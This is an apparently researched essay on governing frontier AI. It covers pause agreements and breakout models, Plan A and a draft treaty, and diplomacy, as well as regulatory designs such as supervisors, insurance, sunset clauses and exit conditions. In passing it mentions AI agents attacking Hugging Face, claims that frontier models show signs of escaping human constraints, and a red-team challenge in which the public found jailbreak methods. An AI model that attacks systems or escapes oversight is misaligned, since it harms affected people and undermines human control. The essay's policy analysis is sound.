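Carlsmith estimates how soon hidden chips could become dangerous. If the computing power needed for a given level of AI keeps halving about every eight months, a secret project with 10% of a paused leader's computing power would match the leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% would need about four and a half. But the whole industry contributed to that rate of progress, and a small secret team would probably be slower unless AI did most of its research. Carlsmith thinks limits on chips could hold for at least a few years but doubts they could hold for decades.

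To be confident that no one anywhere was doing forbidden research, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself". A government that monitors AI researchers' computers and conversations could easily start monitoring its critics too.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan's model of a pause between two countries, *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a difficulty that grows with time. Suppose the leading country is six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying at first accounts for 81% of its progress. If the leader pauses, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

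Those 12 months are the leader's response window. If the follower secretly resumes development, which is called a breakout, the leader has to find out and resume its own development before the follower overtakes it.

During the pause, neither country improves its AI models, but both keep adding chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months. The follower stays exactly as far behind, but a later breakout uses more chips and so takes less time. By month 24, the response window has fallen from 12 months to 5.74.

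Gan then asks whether cheating would pay. In his example, a country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it breaks out without an answer from the other side, and 1.0 if both race. A country that the other catches in time ends up in a race. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, breaking out is no better than keeping the agreement when

1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5, which means *p* ≥ 32%.

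If monitoring would expose an ongoing breakout an average of *m* times a month, the chance of exposing it within *w* months is 1 − exp(−*m*·*w*). That chance reaches 32% when *m*·*w* is about 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring to reach the same chance.

Monitoring at an intensity of *m* exposures a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and keeping the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than racing. So neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, exposures a month. At that intensity, the window has to be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

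| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (exposures a month) | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window passes the critical value at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth, and both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0.

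The date moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
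| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never starts |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries are less tempted to cheat and will pay for more monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds for as long as the example applies, which is until month 31.8. After that, the planned 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed.

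These dates are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides some of the values he gives to survival and to control of the technology, and he calls his other inputs illustrative. He also tries the much higher risks in the scenario that supplies his technical assumptions, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than race. The follower would know this, so monitoring would not deter cheating until six months of safety research had made a race less deadly. The agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

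In Gan's model, a country that cheats has a 68% chance of getting away with it even when deterrence works. The model also counts only spending on monitoring, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. If Coe and Vaynman are right, real countries would accept less monitoring than the countries in the model do. Gan's finding most likely to hold with better estimates is that a visible lead is a poor guide to how much time a country has to respond, because the lead can stay the same while that time halves.

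### When one country slows down alone

In Gan's scenario, the global risk falls from 80% to 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year and moves its research computers to safety work. A joint pause of the same length lowers the risk only slightly more, to 27%. But if the leader pauses alone, the follower has caught up by the end of the year, so the leader has to restart or lose its place. A joint pause can continue, and after 24 months it lowers the risk to 7%.

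Some domestic rules make the world more dangerous. One rule in the model slows development whenever the monthly risk would exceed a ceiling. It lowers the risk from the leader's own models from 75% to 65%, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. Another rule, which makes companies do their research with older models, raises the global risk to 87%. Both rules cause most of their delay near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and this lets the follower's less careful project catch up then. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a very short version of the second rule. Gan's result does not show that two weeks would do harm, but it is a reason to check what a rival would do before making the wait much longer.

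A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period can still help. If the leader devotes 5% of its computing power to making models more capable and 25% to safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41%.

These percentages apply only if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If the other country keeps going until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is 79% even with a 24-month joint pause. An agreement may therefore have to cover what countries do after the pause too.

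### Plan A and the draft treaty

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Gan's scenario, proposed such an agreement in Plan A, which it released in July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan is a story about what the United States and China should do, and AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the two governments make an agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

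In the story described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, two rival countries first halt all new training while they set up inspections. Training then resumes under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. In 2035 they stop at AI about as able as the best human experts, and they spend five years using it to work out how to make more capable AI safe. Even this slower pace brings rapid change, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

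In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes how the countries would check on each other by jointly controlling the supply of new chips, tracing existing ones and moving nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. The group behind the plan estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. If a country had 10 million, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, more than the EU plans for each of its AI gigafactories. The group thinks a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. At the rate of progress that Carlsmith cites, it would match a paused leader in about four years. The threat from a secret project therefore depends heavily on how quickly its researchers could improve algorithms by themselves.

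The other design is the November 2025 draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the treaty's limit. People could keep using existing models.

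| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stops, resumes under a rising limit, then pauses from 2035 to 2040 | Illegal above 10²⁴ operations, and needs approval from 10²² |
| Chips | Nearly all in data centres that both countries audit | No more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites |
| Research | Each country sees the other's, and they negotiate over what to ban | Work that leads towards superintelligence is illegal |
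| If a country breaks the agreement | Both countries lose their computing power | Sanctions, then stronger means of disrupting its project |
| Length | About a decade | Possibly decades |

The choice between a complete halt and careful progress depends on how long an agreement could last and whether more capable AI would do much for safety research. Plan A predicts that a halt would probably collapse within a decade or so, and proposes using the time to make careful progress instead. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* accepts that a halt would be better if the agreement were stable and stronger models did little for safety. Scher and colleagues reply in effect that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, so countries should stop well before that point. They admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, the American lead and some sensitive information.

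Even Plan A's five-year pause is about three times as long as the basic example in Gan's model can support. Plan A's openness about research should make monitoring cheaper, which helps, but it would also narrow the gap between the rivals and leave the leader less time to respond. In the same model, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader gives the leader about three more months to respond, but Plan A would speed up copying by sharing algorithms.

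Limiting the number of chips would lengthen a breakout more directly, but neither design relies on that. Plan A would add data centres during the slowdown. Scher and colleagues concede that scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might make a breakout take a decade or more, but they want to keep existing AI services running.

Plan A tries to deal with the extra chips by having each country build its new data centres near its rival. China would build in Canada, and the United States would build in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its machines before its rival could seize them. This might work if a country left the agreement deliberately, but it requires both governments to put their most valuable technology within reach of a rival's army.

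Rival states might need something that drastic, because promises would be weak. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Promises are usually believable because a country that breaks them loses money or reputation, but a country that expects overwhelming power may not care about those losses. Its leaders may also change their minds, or lose office to people who never made the promise. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals doubt that AI will give anyone that much power, since a little reassurance might then be enough.

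*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to ban. Seeing each other's research would show the two governments what they disagree about but would not settle the disagreement. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Friedman's objection is the more serious one because better inspection technology would not resolve it.

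### Stopping progress and approving more of it

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls a halt "red-lighting" and the approval of further steps "green-lighting". A treaty that only halts progress is simpler, but he doubts it would last for decades and thinks countries are less likely to sign an agreement with no serious plan for moving forward. He would prefer limits that apply again at each new level of capability, with a standard that developers can realistically meet.

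Safety review is fairly straightforward within one country. A company gives a government agency its evidence that its next model will be safe, and the agency approves or rejects the model. The agency does not have to build AI, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without making any. Rival companies can keep their secrets from each other because the agency's staff work for none of them.

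Countries have no such neutral party. If the United States had to show an international agency how its next model worked, it would assume that some of the staff would pass the information to China, where any secret project could use it. The countries could give up secrecy, as Plan A suggests, or give up on approving new models. Inspection software might eventually offer a third option, but judging whether a new kind of model is safe is much harder than checking whether chips are training one.

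Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but thinks its advocates should be franker about the harm restraint could do. His greatest worry is that it could concentrate power. If countries cannot trust an outside agency, they may merge their AI work into a single project, or one country may grow strong enough to impose limits on the others. Whoever ran that project or country would be very hard to remove. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because superintelligence could give a handful of people at one company unrivalled power. Carlsmith accepts that an unrestrained race can also concentrate power, and does not claim to know which danger is greater.

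He also fears that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states, which might use AI to dominate others permanently. Even a joint agreement could cause democracies to lose ground if it gave those states time and information to catch up. He thinks people worried about extinction have sometimes been too quick to dismiss this risk.

Another danger is an overhang, in which society may have to absorb several years of advances at once when a pause ends. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that a badly run pause could use up the leader's advantage, though it still argues that a simple slowdown would probably be better than none.

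### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have agreed on much less than this. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify that either country complies. At the United Nations in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any centralised international control of AI. Donald Trump offered there the same week to lead work on using AI to verify the ban on biological weapons. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

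China has been friendlier to international bodies and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025. But China gives up little by supporting one while American companies lead and the body has no power to inspect anyone. China's willingness to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres would be a much better test of its intentions.

In November 2026, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party journal *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion and said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, so it matters more for what it suggests about Chinese beliefs. Its warnings make it somewhat less likely that China would refuse to slow down because it saw no danger.

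Experts from the two countries have also been meeting unofficially. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019. They have published reports on terminology, which is useful because negotiators must agree on what counts as a "frontier model" before they can limit such models.

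The newest official proposal came on 30 November 2026, when British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

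The proposed headings do not include a limit on pace or chips. Incident reports could still be a useful start, because they reveal less than an inspection and would give rivals some practice in telling each other the truth. The United States and China both belong to the G20, but it works by consensus, so either could remove whatever it disliked.

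## Designing institutions that can tighten and loosen

Whether governments limit AI individually or by treaty, they will probably set the first limit wrong, because nobody can yet measure how dangerous the next models will be. They will need institutions that can tighten the limit if the danger proves greater than expected and loosen it if the danger proves smaller. Most of the proposed designs already have a track record in banking, medicine or other industries.

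### Rules triggered by capability

A capability trigger is a rule that takes effect only when a measurement passes a threshold. It can guard against regulating both too little and too much, because legislators can agree on a strict rule in advance without restricting harmless models in the meantime. But it needs a measurement that people trust. Suppose a law had limited Anthropic's research once its models were improving at twice their old rate. METR's estimate of 1.9 times had a range of 1.5 to 2.8, so it would have been uncertain whether the limit applied. Legislators would have to decide in advance how to handle such a case. Starting the limit when the top of the range reaches two would miss fewer hazards but cause more false alarms than waiting until the bottom does.

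Much of the evidence also comes from the companies. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR asked Anthropic for larger and more precise staff surveys on how much AI was helping with research, and for indicators that give earlier warning.

Thresholds go out of date too. EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it reaches a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model built in 2026 could match one that just reached the threshold in 2024 with about a ninth of the computation, and the presumption would no longer apply to it.

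### Licences in stages

A staged licence lets a developer do more as evidence of safety accumulates. For example, a company might first run a model only in a sealed test environment, then offer it to a few customers, and later release it to everyone.

The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar for medical AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan for changing its software after approval, and changes that follow the plan need no new permission. This avoids the repeated approvals that held up American reactors. But *Beyond P-Values* (2026) points out that the agency's guidance does not specify how to measure safety over time, and suggests reviewing systems with a stable record less often and those close to a safety limit more often.

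Provisional licences have been easier to grant than to withdraw. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration provisionally approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on condition that its maker ran another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. If the licence had been set to expire on a fixed date unless the company produced evidence that the drug worked, the company would have lost sales by delaying.

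Changing the conditions of a licence can also be slow. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that an American agency would normally have to publish new criteria in draft for comment, and that courts could strike down criteria they found arbitrary. Some criteria could be obsolete by the time they took effect.

### Whether legislatures let rules lapse

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. It guards against rules that outlive their purpose, but legislators often renew such rules anyway. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act as an emergency measure after a bombing in 1974. Parliament renewed or replaced it for 26 years, then passed a permanent law. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The fees that drug companies pay for faster reviews are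 a more encouraging case. Congress has renewed them every five years since 1992, and officials and companies use each renewal to renegotiate the review deadlines.

Laws sometimes lapse for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. In July 2023, American security rules for chemical plants expired three days after the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend them. One senator blocked a quick vote, and the Senate did not vote before the deadline. In 2019, Idaho's legislature ended its session without renewing any of the state's administrative code. The governor reissued most of it and let the rest lapse.

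These examples cannot show how often laws lapse, but they suggest that organised interests strongly influence whether a law lapses. Police and intelligence agencies wanted to keep their powers, whereas many AI companies would want a limit on their research to end. A sunset clause may therefore be more likely to end such a limit too early than the history of security laws suggests.

### Britain's financial sandbox

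A regulatory sandbox lets firms test products under supervision before meeting every rule. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016. Firms there try out a new financial product on a limited number of real customers, usually for about six months, and must have a plan to protect those customers if the test fails.

Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that after entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital, were 50% more likely to raise any capital, and were more likely to survive. The regulator accepted only about a third of applicants in the first year, so some of these firms might have done well anyway. The researchers partly accounted for this by comparing firms that entered at different times.

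The study shows that a sandbox can reduce the burden of regulation, but the study did not measure whether customers were safer. A sandbox also works only if failures stay small. That is reasonable to assume for a budgeting app with a few hundred users, but not for AI agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Sandboxes are therefore better suited to small firms that build products on existing models than to developers of frontier models.

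### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, so no regulator has to judge in advance which products are dangerous. It works badly when the harm could exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

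Compulsory insurance could help regulate AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers would assess the risks honestly because their own money would be at stake. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters and charge safer developers lower premiums, but concedes that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe.

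Private insurers have been withdrawing from AI coverage. One reason, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is that they cannot see which models their customers use or whether safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still have no good way to check their customers' precautions. A LawAI post by someone who works for an AI insurer acknowledges that outside checks could turn into box-ticking.

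### Competing private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that governments let private regulators compete. The government would set outcomes and license several organisations to achieve them, and each AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but would lose their licences if they failed to achieve the outcomes. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the regulators could also have authority to impose requirements and collect fines. Under Dean Ball's version, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), companies could choose whether to join, and those that did would gain protection from some lawsuits.

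Such a regulator might keep up with the technology better than a government agency and impose fewer pointless rules. Legislators have begun to try the idea. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five private verifiers, and that a bill in the House of Representatives would require the largest developers to hire one. A similar bill in California failed this year.

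AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 crash. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

Better incentives can make private auditors and regulators more reliable. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues had officials assign pollution auditors to factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard than auditors whom the factories chose and paid, and the factories polluted less. *Both eyes open* (2023), a theoretical study of regulatory markets, warns against paying private regulators only when they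 catch a company breaking the rules. It recommends paying them regularly and withholding the money if they miss a violation they should have caught.

AI is harder to regulate this way than pollution, because officials can measure a chimney's emissions but not how close a model came to causing a catastrophe. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports a House bill, stresses that the government would decide how much risk was acceptable. Companies would therefore not set the standard themselves, but the government would still find it hard to tell a lenient verifier from a good one before a disaster.

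### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors can see a bank's internal records and press it to change risky practices even if it has broken no specific rule.

Some of the best evidence that supervision works comes from 1983, when the office that supervised savings and loan associations in five southern states was moved from Little Rock to Dallas for political reasons. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 people in its supervision department left, and the two remaining field agents had to watch almost 500 institutions. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, found that those institutions took much more risk than others under the same rules. They stopped adding risk after Washington sent in 250 extra staff in 1986. The version published in 2021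 also found that failures cost more because officials took longer to close insolvent institutions.

Strict supervision need not reduce useful activity. Granja and Leuz's *The Death of a Regulator* studied banks that came under stricter supervisors after Congress abolished a lenient agency. Those banks increased their lending to small businesses by about 10%, especially where they had improved their management.

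The worst recent failure was Silicon Valley Bank. As Tarullo (2026) describes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, the bank had quadrupled in size in a few years, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. When its own models showed trouble, the bank changed the models' assumptions. Supervisors noticed some of the problems but acted slowly. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Its reported capital had been well above the legal minimum, because the rules let it ignore losses on bonds it had not sold.

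Tarullo thinks such failures will recur. In good times, few people want banks to lend less. When regulators proposed caution about commercial property loans in 2006, members of Congress from both parties complained. More than 500 banks failed over the next few years, many after heavy losses on such loans. AI supervisors would face similar pressure while the industry was creating wealth and nothing terrible had happened.

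### Capture, and the independence of AI evaluators

Capture occurs when regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. David Beim, a former banker who studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, found what he calls the weak form of capture, in which regulators are too timid. He gave two main causes in his testimony in *Senate Hearing 113-570*. Able regulators hope for better-paid jobs in banking, and they depend on bankers to explain what banks are doing. Around 1980, when Beim was selling swaps, then a new financial product, officials from the New York Fed came to ask him how swaps worked.

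Beim wanted to bar regulators from working for any bank for three years after they left their agency. The New York Fed already moved its examiners to a different bank every three to five years. The OCC, another bank regulator, went further and planned to move hundreds of examiners out of bank offices, but its new head, a former banker, dropped the plan as impractical, according to American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site*. Examiners' managers can also be captured. At a third agency, GAO found examiners who complained that managers had changed their conclusions without consulting them.

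AI evaluators may be easier to capture than bank supervisors because they have less power. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that a supervisor needs both access to information and the power to punish, or it may know about a disaster but be unable to stop it. METR has "employee-like access" to Anthropic, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of what Altman promised.

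The evaluators' independence is in dispute too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that many evaluators share staff, board members and funders with one another and with the industry. Many of those funders belong to the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction from AI, and Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports attacks on evaluators for those ties. Ties to the industry might make evaluators too lenient, while fear of extinction might make them too strict. Still, METR published an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration that was awkward for the company, so giving evaluators access has some value even when they have no power over the company.

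Proper supervision of frontier AI companies would not be expensive. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank groups. Assigning 20 people to each of six frontier AI companies would take only 120 people, though it could be hard to find that many experts who did not want to work for those companies.

### What would end a limit

A limit on AI needs a clear exit condition because the people who agree to start it may have different reasons for wanting it. If a treaty says only that limits will end "when AI is safe", a country eager to resume development will soon say that it is, and a more cautious one may never agree. The treaty will probably collapse early if each country can judge for itself, but if ending it requires everyone's consent, the most cautious country can make it permanent.

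In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke considers which conditions for lifting a limit would be better. A good condition should reflect the real danger, be easy to verify and leave countries some freedom to change their minds. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't reflect the danger, and companies could spend the last months preparing to speed up development as soon as the limit ends. An absence of accidents is also fairly easy to check, but accidents with today's models tell us little about the risks of stronger ones, and someone who wanted the limit to continue could cause an accident on purpose.

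The right condition depends on the purpose of the limit.

| Purpose | A condition that fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep control of AI systems | Researchers can explain a powerful model's behaviour from its inner workings, or prove limits on it | Nobody can yet do this for a frontier model |
| Prevent misuse | Skilled, well-paid testers cannot make the model give dangerous help | Others may succeed later |
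| Prepare for mass unemployment | Each government publishes a plan | The plan may be useless |
| End the race | Countries run a joint AI project | Whoever controls it could become very powerful |

One case that Finke describes shows the weakness in the second row. Testers spent 3,000 hours on a model without finding a method that worked on all ten forbidden requests. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people found such a method within five days.

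Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose conditions, because nobody can yet write a condition that meets every aim. If the countries cannot agree on conditions within the five years, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it end. After extraordinary events, a country could also leave with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

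This would keep the agreement from becoming permanent by accident, but a country that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to end. Nuclear treaties with time limits have been both extended and left to expire. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years how long to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026.

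### A full stop or a slower climb

Calero argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that pauses usually come at the wrong time. Safety work is most useful in a critical window, when models are strong enough to study but not yet very dangerous. Suppose capability stands at 30 on some scale and rises 10 points a year, and the window runs from 50 to 60. Without a pause, researchers get one year inside the window. A six-month pause today would delay the window by six months without lengthening it. If chips and algorithms improve during the pause, making progress a quarter faster afterward, researchers would get less than ten months. Halving the speed of progress inside the window would give them two years.

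Calero therefore prefers graduated limits on the computing power each company can use for research. The scheme would combine a cap that rises over time, a tax that increases as a company nears the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs. A company could earn a higher cap by showing that it can handle faster progress safely. By one estimate for one company, final training runs use only about a tenth of its research computing power, so limiting only those runs would leave most research on algorithms unrestricted.

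The best reply is that time before the window is not necessarily wasted. In Gan's model, even a pause at the start greatly reduced the risk, because the lab moved its computers to safety research. Calero also accepts that lingering in the window gives thieves more time to steal powerful models. He adds that a pause could be right if danger arrives suddenly or without warning signs, because a company that only slowed down could then pass the point where it should have stopped.

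A regulator with access to a company's records could probably enforce graduated limits, though the company might disguise research as customer service. Rival states would find compliance with such limits much harder to check, and a ban on large training runs would be simpler for them.

### What happens if nobody decides

Suppose a law limits research computing once AI clearly more than doubles the speed of AI research. A month after evaluators report that this has happened, every frontier company has to hold its research computing at its current level for 12 months. In the ninth month, the evaluators publish new evidence, and the legislature has three months to respond.

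Legislators can lift the limit if the evidence shows that faster research is safe, or extend it if the evidence shows that it is dangerous. If they do nothing, whether the limit ends or continues depends on the law's default.

| New evidence | Default of expiry | Default of renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | The limit ends without a vote | The limit continues unless legislators lift it |
| Clearly dangerous | The limit ends unless legislators extend it | The limit continues without a vote |
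| Unclear | The limit ends | The limit continues |

Say the chances of these three results are 40%, 20% and 40%, and that a quarter of the unclear cases are really dangerous. Legislators respond to clear evidence half the time and never to unclear evidence. Under a default of expiry, the limit wrongly ends in 20% of cases, half of them clear and half unclear. Under a default of renewal, it wrongly continues in 50% of cases, 20% clear and 30% unclear. If *M* is the cost of a missed hazard and *F* the cost of another year of needless delay, renewal is the better default when

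0.5 × *F* < 0.2 × *M*, which means *M* is more than 2.5 times *F*.

An exit condition that took effect automatically whenever the evidence was clear would cut the errors under either default, to 10% with expiry and 30% with renewal.

The calculation covers only one year. If the limit renews by default, results could be unclear every year and the losses from delay would keep growing, but if it expires by default, a single mistake could be irreversible. One compromise is to renew the limit automatically once and then require a vote. Another is to let the limit rise by a set amount each year unless the regulator publishes a reason to hold it down.

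### Discretion and fixed rules

| Design | Error it mainly guards against | What it needs | How it has failed or could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability triggers | Both | Measurements people trust | Thresholds go out of date |
| Staged licences | Too little regulation | Power to withdraw permission | An ineffective drug stayed on sale for four years |
| Sunset clauses | Too much | Legislators who vote in time | Routine renewal, or lapse by accident |
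| Sandboxes | Too much | Failures that stay small | Dangerous systems may escape |
| Liability and insurance | Too little | Companies or insurers able to pay | Nobody can pay for the worst disasters |
| Private regulators | Both | Outcomes that officials can measure | Companies choose lenient ones |
| Supervisors inside companies | Too little | Legal power and expertise | Timidity and capture |
| Graduated computing limits | Both | A way to tell research from other work | Nobody has tried them |

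Supervisors and private regulators rely on discretion, which lets them respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. It also lets them go easy on a company they admire or hope to work for. Fixed dates and thresholds are harder to bend, but they become outdated, as the capital rules did for Silicon Valley Bank. Trying to combine the two can backfire. Tarullo warns that when agencies make supervisors follow standard procedures, they may discourage the judgement that makes supervision useful, while still burdening banks with unnecessary demands.

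It may work better to start a limit with an automatic trigger, because that is when companies will lobby hardest against it and supervisors will be most tempted to wait. Experts could then adjust the threshold or the cap at their discretion, as long as they published their reasons and applied every change to all companies. Governments adjusted the limits on ozone-destroying gases in much this way, and no company could negotiate a private exemption with its inspector.
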